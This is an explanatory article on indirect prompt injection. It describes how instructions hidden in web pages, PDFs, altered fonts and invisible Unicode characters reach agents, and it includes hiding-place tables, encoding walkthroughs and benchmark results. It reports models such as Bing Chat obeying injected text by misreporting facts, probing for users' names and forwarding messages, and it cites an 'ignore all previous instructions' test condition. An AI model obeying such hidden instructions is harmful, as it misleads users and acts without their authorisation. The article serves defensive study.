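# Hidden instructions in tool outputs: how concealed text in web pages, documents and databases steers language models

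## Tool return values and indirect prompt injection

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as programs that fetch web pages or query customer databases. A tool return value is the text or data that a tool returns to the model, and much of it comes from people whom neither the user nor the developer knows. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in such third-party content so that a model reading it follows them. Hidden instructions are instructions placed where a person viewing the content normally does not see them, such as in white type on a white page.

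### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an article at a given address. The application sends the model the user's message and a description of each tool it may call. The model responds with a structured request that names the fetch tool and supplies the address. It cannot open the page itself; according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software fetches the page, adds the text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either calls another tool, which repeats the loop, or gives a final answer, which ends it.

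A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output. Each pass through the loop normally resends what came before, so a page the agent opened early in a task is still in the context when it makes later decisions. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and a research paper at about 125,000, while the user's request might be twenty. Strangers therefore write most of what the model reads in a browsing task, although a newer version of the tool lets the model filter a page with code before the text enters the context.

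Some agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions, and often scripts, for performing a type of task. A skill's text joins the context too, and the agent should follow it. If the skill's instructions include opening a web page, the page's text enters the same context but doesn't have the skill's authority.

According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, when the developer's own code runs a tool, the result goes back in a message with the role "user", which also carries what the person typed. A type label on the block of text marks it as a tool result.

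### Instructions and data in one sequence

People can easily tell a request from the article it concerns, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Attackers have typed database commands into web forms for nearly thirty years, and parameterised queries stop these attacks by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the form's contents as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models and doubts that anyone will find one. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, likewise trace the weakness to the lack of a safety feature that is standard in other areas of computing.

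Even at its first layer, an ordinary language model doesn't distinguish instructions from data. It turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the vector for "delete" is the same whether the user typed the word or a web page contained it. The model has to infer the difference from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction into the embeddings. If *e* is a token's usual embedding, the model uses *e* when the token belongs to an instruction and *Re* when it belongs to data, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. After ordinary fine-tuning with no safety examples, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but they still followed more than a third of the injections on the harder benchmark despite having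 an unambiguous signal for which tokens were data.

Commercial systems mostly rely on role markers, which are special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and on training that teaches the model which source to obey when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources, from highest to lowest authority, as system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts in which a higher-ranked message sets a rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message tries to get the model to break it. A short script checks the reply. The score on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user messages rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and resistance to injected tool outputs improved on two benchmarks. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed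 at 0.86. This kind of training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a tool's output, but it can still follow them.

There is some evidence about why models follow instructions in tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they relabelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never passed 20%. The models had apparently inferred the role from the style of the text. They had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish roles better.

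The protection that markers and training provide in practice varies widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 model configurations through 1,824 scenarios in which a tool's output contained an instruction that the user had not authorised. On average, the models resisted it 69.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% when a user tried to override the system's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every time, and Qwen 3 235B-A22B resisted 5.4% of the time. A detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised Grok 4.20's resistance rate from 31.0% to 88.9% but had no measurable effect on Qwen's.

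A perfect score on this benchmark means that the model resisted the attacks in it, but the model may not resist others. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a failed attempt. Ye and colleagues cite earlier red-teaming work in which people routinely broke models with near-perfect benchmark results.

### From search spam to Bing Chat

Hidden text is much older than language models. Website owners used to fill pages with keywords in the background colour so that search engines would index words visitors couldn't see. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that the same white-on-white technique has now appeared in a US court filing. Hidden keywords could at best raise a page's search ranking, but a language model may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads.

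The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Their best-known target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open when used from a sidebar in the Edge browser. The researchers wrote instructions into HTML comments, notes in a page's source that browsers do not display. They kept the pages on their own machines so that no member of the public could find them by accident.

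Bing Chat followed the instructions in the comments. In various sessions it summarised search results wrongly, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, refused to use *The New York Times* as a source and tried to get the user to reveal their real name. One demonstration, which the researchers labelled "Prompts as SEO", produced advertising that the user could not recognise as advertising. In most cases the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the session. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain prompts, but accepted the same prompts when they came from a page.

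The team also built mock applications with email, an address book and a memory. In one test, the model forwarded an injected message to the user's contacts. In another, it saved part of the injected text to memory and followed the injected instructions again in a later session.

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that indirect prompt injection is possible, but they reported no success rates because open-ended chats are hard to score. Their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, though their attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs. Several current models would ignore most of those prompts, so the results are more useful for understanding how the attack works than for estimating how often it would succeed today.

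### The threat model

The attacker needs no account on the victim's system, only the ability to write something the agent will read. Anyone can publish a page and wait for an agent to retrieve it, or send an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. Greshake and colleagues also describe a cruder route, in which the user copies text from a hostile site and pastes it into the chat. An organisation's own records can also carry an attacker's instructions. A support ticket, for example, is a database record whose contents an outsider wrote. McCauley and colleagues put their test instructions in a support ticket, a product description and a code repository's README file.

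David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The candidate controls the document. The recruiter would see a normal CV on opening it, but may well never open it and see only the score. The content the model receives depends on the page representation, which is the form in which the page reaches it. Raw HTML, extracted plain text and a screenshot of the same page can differ in exactly the places where someone has hidden something.

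The tools a model can use limit the harm an injection can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A scoring model with no other tools can produce a bad score, but one that can also read the recruiter's mailbox and send messages can do more harm. The programmer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta", which *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) defines as private data, untrusted content and tools that reach the outside world. A fetch tool can supply the last two by itself, since it brings in outside content and the address it requests can carry data out. Anthropic therefore restricts which addresses Claude may fetch, though Willison (2026) reports that a researcher found a hole in that design.

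Injected instructions can corrupt an agent's answer, making it false, slanted or incomplete. They can also cause an unauthorised action, meaning one the user never asked for, such as sending a file or closing a ticket. A permission check can stop an unauthorised action, but it can't detect a misleading summary when the agent was supposed to write a summary.

Models also tend to be worse at protecting the accuracy and completeness of their answers than at resisting forbidden actions. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models resisted instructions to close other customers' tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport a tool's output only 45.4% of the time. GLM 5 resisted about nine in ten attempts to trigger forbidden actions, but only 56.8% of those aimed at the accuracy or completeness of its answer. Grok 4.20 was an exception, doing better on accuracy (75.8%) than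 on forbidden actions (46.2%). A single score for "prompt injection resistance" can therefore hide the weakness that matters for a given use.

Poisoned return values differ from two related attacks, malicious tool descriptions and malicious skills. The model receives a tool's description before making any call and relies on it to learn what the tool does. If the tool's supplier writes hostile instructions into that description, the tool itself is malicious, and removing it solves the problem. When a return value is poisoned, the fetch tool is working as intended but has returned a hostile page. Similarly, a malicious skill contains hostile instructions itself, while a legitimate skill may send the agent to a page that someone else has tampered with.

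Indirect prompt injection also differs from attacks in which the user types a malicious prompt to get past a developer's rules or a model's safety training. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and has no reason to suspect that anyone else is giving the model instructions.

### What concealment adds

Concealing instructions keeps people from noticing them, which helps an attacker a lot when people and models read the same content, such as a CV, an email or a public page whose editors would delete an odd paragraph addressed to AI systems. It helps less when an agent fetches pages alone and nobody looks at them.

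Concealment does not explain why the model obeys. McCauley and colleagues did not hide their injected instructions, and the average model still followed about three in ten of them. Ye and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. They gave agents a web page to summarise, with an injected command to upload a secret file. The standard command worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. When they kept the command and its route into the context the same but added a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

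In a further 1,000 attempts, the command stayed fixed and only the framing around it varied. The upload succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activations least resembled those for user text, and 70% of the time when they most resembled them. This is a correlation across framings, but it also suggests that success depends on whether the model processes the text as something its user would say.

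Hiding an instruction can make the attack fail, because some software removes invisible text before passing the content to the model.

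## Which hidden text survives conversion to model input

Hidden text reaches a model only if the agent's software keeps content that a browser doesn't display. The browser and the agent's software receive the same reply from a web server. It starts with headers, which are short lines of technical information such as the file type, followed by a body, which for a web page is HTML. HTML is text marked up with tags that divide the page into elements, such as paragraphs and images. Tags can also carry attributes, such as the alt text that describes an image to blind users. A second language, CSS, sets each element's colour, size and position. A browser uses all of this to draw the page, while an agent's software often does something much simpler.

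### Page representations

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, gave models the same pages in four representations. The raw response was the server's whole reply, including the headers. The HTML kept the tags, attributes, scripts and comments. For the plain text, they removed the markup with Beautiful Soup, a widely used Python library. For the structured snapshot, they loaded the page in a real browser with Playwright, a browser automation tool, and generated an outline of the loaded page. Many agents use a fifth representation, the screenshot.

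Length is a strong reason not to give the model a page's full HTML. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of nested HTML but only a few lines in a snapshot of the accessibility tree, the description of a page that browsers build for screen readers. Under the web's accessibility rules, the tree omits elements hidden with the CSS setting display:none and elements that the page's author has marked as hidden from screen readers. It includes alt text. It also normally includes white text on a white page, because colour doesn't affect what the tree contains.

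Snapshots differ in whether they include hidden text, so knowing that an agent uses one doesn't settle whether such text reaches the model. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of smartphone automation, notes that the interface trees phone agents read include hidden and off-screen elements. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) describes a text view of phone screens that lists only the elements visible on the screen. The view's developers planted hidden labels in a test page to check that it left them out.

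A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, but software can still read text in it that a person would miss. In *PhantomLint* (2025), Toby Murray describes a detector he built that compares a document's stored text with the text that optical character recognition (OCR) finds in an image of it. He reports that the OCR program could read letters one shade away from white on a white background, so he had to blur low-contrast areas to bring it nearer to human eyesight. Agents that rely on screenshots may also receive some stored text. The browsing agent in *WebFovea* (2026) gets its answers from screenshots but can check a value with a tool that returns up to 600 characters of the page's underlying text.

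### Hiding places in a web page

Instructions can be hidden outside a page's ordinary text. A site's operator can put them in a custom HTTP header, and most of the headers that Khodayari and Acharya found were named X-AI or X-LLM. The HTML itself can hold them in comments, like those that Greshake and colleagues used against Bing Chat, or in meta tags, which contain descriptions for search engines and link previews. They can also be in JSON-LD, a block of structured data, mainly for search engines, inside a script element, or in attributes such as alt text, labels for screen readers and custom data fields. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested eight hiding places, including an attribute containing an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

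Other methods leave the instruction in an ordinary paragraph or box and use CSS to keep people from seeing it. The setting display:none removes the element from the layout, while visibility:hidden leaves a gap where it would have been. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also lists zero-size text, transparent text, text in the background colour and text positioned thousands of pixels off the screen. Murray adds text clipped to zero area and text underneath another element.

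Ordinary websites use some of the same techniques. Designers often put text off-screen so that only screen readers announce it. *MIT Technology Review* loads its articles in full and covers them with a subscription pop-up. Digital Scholarship's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) reports that two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, could read the article underneath. Those browsers would presumably also have received any instruction placed there.

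The boundary between hidden and hard-to-read text is not sharp. Khodayari and Acharya counted text as hidden if it was at most one pixel high or if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. That ratio is the usual accessibility minimum for body text, and many people can read text somewhat below it.

The table shows whether text in each hiding place reaches the model. "Usually" and "varies" mark results that depend on the software.

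| Hiding place | Raw response | HTML | Plain text | Structured snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
| Meta tag | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| JSON-LD | Yes | Yes | Varies | Usually no | No |
| Alt text | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually yes | Usually no |
| Screen-reader label | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually yes | No |
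| Custom data attribute | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| display:none | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Usually no | No |
| Zero-size or one-pixel text | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Varies | No |
| Text in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Usually yes | Usually no |
| Off-screen text | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Usually yes | No |
| Text under another element | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Varies | No |

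The plain-text results follow from how a typical text extractor works. It parses the HTML into a tree and joins the text nodes, which are the stretches of text between tags. It doesn't apply the CSS, so a sentence in white type or far off the screen comes out looking the same as the visible sentences around it. Comments and attribute values aren't text nodes, so the extractor normally skips them.

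Raw HTML often includes clues that text is hidden, such as the markers around a comment or the styling that moves a paragraph off-screen. Khodayari and Acharya think the loss of such clues explains why the models in their tests followed instructions most often in plain text. The styling isn't always in the HTML, however, because many sites keep their CSS in a separate file. The HTML may then show only the name of a paragraph's class, and the model can't tell from the name whether the class is invisible.

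Comments also survive whenever an agent reads a file without converting it. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes this problem in skills, which are often written in a format that allows HTML comments. A person who reviews the formatted document won't see the comments, but the agent loads the raw file.

Whether hidden text reaches the model can also depend on when the software reads the page. Unit 42 found a page with a script that held an encoded instruction, waited, then decoded it and inserted it as invisible off-screen text. A tool that downloads the HTML without running scripts would receive only the encoded string, while one that opens the page in a browser and waits long enough could extract the readable sentence. Another script on the page drew text as pixels on a canvas. An ordinary text extractor would miss that text because a canvas contains no text nodes, but according to Unit 42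 some scrapers recover it through OCR or accessibility features.

Attackers rarely know how their target converts content to model input, but they can hide instructions in several places at once. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on a single page.

### Six instructions on a council page

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test using a mock council page about bin collections. Saxton put the page online briefly on 15 September 2026, then showed it to a multi-agent system he runs at home. The page listed an annual subscription at £52 and a second bin at £40, with collections on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south.

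Saxton added six instructions for AI systems. He put one each in an HTML comment, a display:none block, white text on a white background, an image's alt text and a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell him that the subscription was free.

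The text extractor dropped the comment and the alt text. The visible note and three of the five concealed instructions arrived as page text, just like the collection days. Raw HTML would have included all six instructions. A standard accessibility snapshot would probably have kept the alt text and dropped the display:none block and the one-pixel element.

Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and did not act on them. Saxton checked and found no new files, tasks, sent emails or extra agents.

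Saxton's system also had a safeguard that didn't depend on the model. Once an agent has read a web page, a program that runs before each tool call blocks any call for the rest of the run that would write, send or execute. The program blocked nothing in this test because the model never attempted a forbidden action. Saxton says he relies on the program rather than the model's refusal because the next page will have different wording.

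The test is good evidence of which text reaches the model, because the same extractor would produce the same text from that page again, whichever model read it. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model would obey that text. There were only three runs, with one page and one set of instructions. Even if the runs were independent, a system that obeyed at least one instruction in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of passing all three. The instructions were also blunt requests on an unrelated subject, which may be easier for a model to recognise than a more plausible attack.

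### Different tools from the same company

Saxton's earlier tests suggest that his extractor was not unusual. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) reports that white text and text meant only for screen readers got through every extractor he tried, though he describes the tests as small and informal. The tests also showed that an agent's main model may not receive the page. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the web fetch tool usually passes the page to a separate model call and gives the main model only the answer. Anthropic describes this in its documentation as "lossy by design".

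A summary can omit a hidden instruction, repeat it, or be influenced by it. Saxton still sees a security benefit in summarizing, because it keeps the page's own text away from the model that controls the tools. But Claude Code can easily bypass this separation if it has permission to run commands, because it can download a page with curl, a standard command-line program, and read the raw HTML, including comments. A user may not notice that Claude Code has switched from a summary to raw HTML partway through a task.

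Unlike Claude Code, the fetch tool in Anthropic's API has no summarising step, according to tests by the developer rhyannonjoy, so fetched content goes straight into the main model's context. Another tester had reported that Claude Code's summarising model sometimes received only a page's CSS, but rhyannonjoy could not reproduce this with the API tool. A test of one product is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both come from the same company and run the same model.

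### Hidden text in PDFs

When Anthropic released the API tool, Willison (2025) noted in *Claude API* that it also extracts text from PDFs. A PDF page is a list of drawing commands, known as a content stream. The commands set a font, colour and position, then draw characters. A PDF reader carries out these commands to produce the page, whereas a text extractor mostly collects the characters.

The simplest ways to hide text in a PDF are the same as on the web: white text, tiny or transparent text, and text underneath an image. PDFs also have text rendering mode 3, which tells the viewer to draw neither the inside nor the outline of each letter. The text stays in the content stream, and a person can still select it. Scanning software uses mode 3 for a legitimate purpose, placing invisible text over the image of a scanned page so that people can search and copy it. An extractor that discarded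 all invisible text would return nothing from many scanned documents.

Text can also be outside the part of the page that a PDF viewer displays. Each PDF page has a MediaBox, which defines the whole sheet, and may have a smaller CropBox, which defines the area to show. Extractors can pick up text that lies between the two. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extractor, ignores text beyond the MediaBox, but that ChatGPT still received it. He also tested layers, which let an author switch groups of content on and off, and found that text in a switched-off layer reached ChatGPT but was missing from pdftotext's output.

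Checking a PDF with one extractor is therefore not enough if the model's software uses another. Murray's detector had to remove every CropBox, enlarge every MediaBox and switch on every layer before the library it used returned all the text.

For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 9,774 PDFs with injected instructions. They placed the instructions on or off the page, in invisible, tiny, white or low-contrast text. They checked the files with raw extraction of the content stream and with two Python libraries, pdfplumber and pypdf. A file entered the collection only if raw extraction recovered the instruction and the visible page still looked clean. Because the researchers rejected the failures, the collection shows that many combinations of these methods can work, but not what share of hidden text survives in ordinary use.

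Extraction also removes the evidence that the text was hidden. The plain text lacks the coordinates, rendering mode and font, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that software should inspect a PDF before converting it. A filter that works only on the extracted text can check a sentence's wording but not its position on the page, which may have been the most suspicious thing about it.

### Fonts that display different characters

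Some hidden instructions are displayed as different words. A document stores each letter as a numeric code, and the font determines which shape, or glyph, to draw for that code. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered this mapping in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*. A TrueType font finds a glyph's number by adding an offset to the character's code, so changing the offset can make the code for "3" appear as "a". By changing many characters this way, an attacker can make a stored sentence appear on screen as a different one.

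Web pages and PDFs can both carry their own fonts, so the method works in both. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a person opening a research paper would see what looked like a copyright notice at the top, but a text extractor would return an instruction to write a positive review. The text had a normal size, colour and position, so a check for white or off-screen text would have found nothing. Xiong and colleagues also ran their altered fonts through 60 antivirus products. None flagged them, which is unsurprising because a font with unusual shapes contains no harmful code.

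OCR defeats this method because it reads the shapes on the page and ignores the stored codes, but it takes more computation than reading the stored text. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) found that online services avoided OCR for this reason. They created PDFs whose displayed and stored text differed, and used them to mislead a conference's system for assigning reviewers, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and three search engines. Criminals have also used the idea. Proofpoint's *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection* describes a fake bank login page whose source text was scrambled and became readable only in the page's own font.

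A page can also do the reverse and show a person text that the model can't read. The browser security company LayerX made a page that told visitors to run a command that would have given an attacker remote control of their computer. In the HTML, these instructions were a meaningless string of characters, which the page's font displayed as readable text. The HTML also contained harmless video game fan fiction, which the page hid from people by shrinking it to one pixel and matching its colour to the background. In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and none of them spotted the danger.

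The page contained no instruction to the model, so this is not prompt injection in the usual sense. The assistants gave bad advice because they had the wrong text. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) compares the method with ClickFix scams, which trick people into infecting their own computers. LayerX says it reported the problem to the companies and that Microsoft fixed it, Google first gave it high priority and then closed the report, and most of the others said it was outside the scope of their security programmes. LayerX also says the attack affects every AI system, but its test covered only assistants that read the HTML without rendering the page. An assistant that worked from a screenshot would at least have received the words the user saw.

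A mismatch between stored and displayed characters doesn't prove an attack. *WebFovea* found live websites that store digits as rarely used characters and rely on a custom font to display them correctly. On one site, only 3.5% of a line was disguised this way, but that part was the value the agent needed. The agent's text tool replaces such characters with question marks and reports how many it replaced, and the agent reads the value from the screenshot instead.

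## Zero-width and tag characters in controlled tests

Some characters are invisible without any styling or special font. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. Some of its characters only affect the text around them or carry information for software, and most programs display nothing for them. An attacker can therefore use them to hide a sentence in a plain text file, an email or a database field, where white type and altered fonts may not be available. Text extractors usually keep these characters because they are part of the text.

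*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, classifies an HTML comment as a way of delivering an instruction, but groups invisible Unicode with changes to the instruction itself, such as encoding and translation. The difference matters for detection because a program can still recognise invisible characters after conversion to plain text, whereas white text loses the colour that hid it.

### Code points, glyphs and tokens

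Each character has a number called a code point, which programmers write in hexadecimal after "U+", so the letter "e" is U+0065. A font determines how each code point looks, but a language model doesn't use fonts. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works on the code points or the bytes that store them, so invisible characters become tokens too, as *Out of Sight* (2026) explains.

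Attackers mostly use two kinds of invisible character: zero-width characters and Unicode tag characters. Zero-width characters take up no space on screen, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks where a line may break. Tag characters occupy the block from U+E0000 to U+E007F and mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text but has since abandoned that use.

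Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, uses the letter "e" to show how the concealment works. Adding E0000 to the letter's code point gives the tag character U+E0065. The ordinary letter takes one byte, 65, and the tag version takes four, F3 A0 81 A5. The font has no glyph for the tag character, so the screen shows nothing, but the tokenizer receives all four bytes.

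Rashidi then tried eight ways of planting instructions in what a tool's supplier sends to an agent. All eight put the instruction into the text that the agent would pass to its model. Only the instruction written in tag characters was missing from the view in which a user approves the tool, which was expected because Rashidi produced that view with a script that removed invisible characters. The study used no language model, so it shows that the instructions can reach the text a model would receive but doesn't test whether a model would follow them.

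Whether a person can see these characters depends on the software. In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* linked to a file with a hidden message between two square brackets. Some readers saw only the brackets, but others, mostly on Windows, saw accented letters and boxes because their browsers had applied the wrong text encoding. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a more systematic check of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. In all three, 130 of the characters had no visible effect, though the researchers warn that some may show up in other programs.

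### One message in two encodings

The hidden message in Language Log's file was "Language Log", which has 12 characters, counting the space. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to a character's code point gives its tag version, so "L" (U+004C) becomes U+E004C. The whole message needs 12 tag characters, or 48 bytes.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested tags alongside a longer encoding, zero-width binary, which uses the zero-width space for 0 and another invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), for 1. The ASCII number for "L" is 76, or 01001100 in binary, so the letter becomes eight invisible characters. The 12-character message needs 12 × 8 = 96 of them, which take up 288 bytes at three bytes each, compared with 12 bytes for the ordinary text.

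A model also has to decode the two encodings differently. For every tag letter, the first three bytes are the same and the last is the ordinary letter's byte plus 64. A model could learn this as a second alphabet. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* repeats a similar explanation from Rich Harang, that the tokenizer splits each tag character into a prefix and the original letter. This is close, although the bytes don't literally contain the original letter. The model would also need examples to learn the alphabet, and Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has suggested that the models' training data contained tag characters.

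A model reading zero-width binary has to group the characters in eights, convert each group to a number and look up the letter. According to Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, many models interpret tag characters directly as instructions, but for codes built from two invisible characters they usually need a prompt that explains the decoding, or a tool that can run code. Models usually need the same help with variation selectors, 256 invisible characters that normally choose between versions of the preceding character. An attacker can match each selector to one of the 256 possible values of a byte and so encode any data.

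### Split words, flags and Indic scripts

Invisible characters can also be used to evade filters without encoding a hidden message. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe phishing emails in which the sender inserted a single tag character, the tag version of a space, between "fun" and "ding". The recipient still saw "funding", but a filter searching for that exact word would miss it. A machine-learning filter might also fail, since its tokenizer could split the word into unfamiliar pieces. The emails that Microsoft examined contained no instructions to an AI system.

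Phishers split words so that software misses text people can still read, whereas encoding an instruction hides it from people but not from software. An attacker can use both methods together, because an instruction may have to get past a filter before a model can read it. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested both on six systems that screen prompts for attacks, putting zero-width characters between the letters of visible words and writing whole texts in tag characters.

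Ordinary text also uses invisible characters. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each contain tag characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that England's consists of seven code points displayed as one flag. They are a black flag, the tag letters g, b, e, n and g, and a closing tag. Microsoft's first detector searched emails for any tag character, so it kept catching harmless messages that contained one of the three flags. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) combines several emoji into one, and Indic scripts use it to control how neighbouring letters join. Software that strips every invisible character can therefore damage legitimate text.

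Counting invisible characters would greatly overstate the number of attacks. When Rehberger scanned two public collections of skills in February 2026, he found invisible characters but no hidden instructions. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that most of the hits were emoji and a few were test cases for security scanners.

### From Goodside's post to company filters

Riley Goodside, then a prompt engineer at Scale AI, published the tag-character technique on Twitter on 11 January 2024. In his demonstration, as Protect AI describes it, the user asked a general question about some pasted text that looked harmless but ended with a string of tag characters. ChatGPT followed the invisible instructions and called DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make a picture. Another Twitter user soon pointed out that Grok was also affected.

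Rehberger took up the idea within days. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* credits Goodside with the discovery and introduces a program that converts text to tag characters and back. The program gave the technique its usual name, ASCII smuggling. Rehberger also noticed that models could write tag characters in their replies, so an injected instruction could make a model add private data to an answer, and the user might copy it elsewhere without seeing it. According to Croft's *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*, two other researchers reported in February 2024 that invisible text in a bug report made an assistant at HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, overrate the bug.

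Companies responded at different times and in different parts of their software. Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, summarising 2024 reporting by Ars Technica, says that ChatGPT's web app stopped processing the characters while OpenAI's API, the service developers use, still accepted them; the API later stopped accepting them too. By 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, OpenAI generally dealt with tag characters in the model or the API. Some coding tools built on other companies' models removed the characters themselves, but many did not. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail found that Gemini's software passed every code point to the model unchanged.

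These reports showed that the attack worked on particular products at particular times. They gave little idea of how often a model would follow the hidden instructions, or which conditions made it more likely to do so.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

Graves set out to measure this with a test that reverses the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and software can't. The test gives models text that people can't see.

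He wrote 30 trivia questions and gave each a hidden instruction to reply with a wrong answer. He placed the invisible characters between the first and second words of each question. Only replies containing the hidden answer alone counted as compliance; those containing both answers counted as partial.

Each question appeared in two encodings, zero-width binary and tag characters, and at four hint levels:

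- The model received no hint.
- The system message listed the code points and stated that they encoded a hidden instruction.
- The system message gave the full decoding rules.
- The system message gave the full rules, and the hidden text told the model to ignore all previous instructions before stating the wrong answer.

Graves tested two encodings at four levels each, plus a condition with no hidden text. Each of these nine conditions had 30 questions, for 270 cases. Graves ran the cases on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and usually repeated each case three times. Extra pilot runs in some conditions brought the total to 8,308 graded replies.

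The table gives the compliance rates. The first two columns combine both encodings and all hint levels, and the last two combine runs with and without the tool.

| Model | Tool off | Tool on | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
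| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

The tool, a code interpreter, raised compliance in every model. In their replies, models that complied had typically written a short program to subtract E0000 from each tag character or to turn the zero-width characters into binary digits. This decoding is awkward for a language model to do directly but trivial in Python. An agent that can only fetch pages and send email would get no such help.

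The paper also ranks the models overall, from Sonnet at 47.4% to GPT-4o-mini at 0.9%. It labels the ranking "tools ON", but the figures are too low for that. For example, Haiku's 25.0% is exactly midway between its rates of 0.8% without the tool and 49.2% with it. The ranking evidently combines both kinds of run, so the table's separate columns are the ones to use.

### How much the hints contributed

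Tool access had little effect without a hint, though Graves names it as the main factor. In the unhinted runs, compliance was at most 1.1% with the tool off and between 0% and 11% with it on. The averages in the table are much higher because six of the eight conditions with hidden text also included a hint. If the conditions were about equal in size, Haiku's average of 49.2% with the tool on implies that it complied in roughly 62% to 66% of those runs that included a hint.

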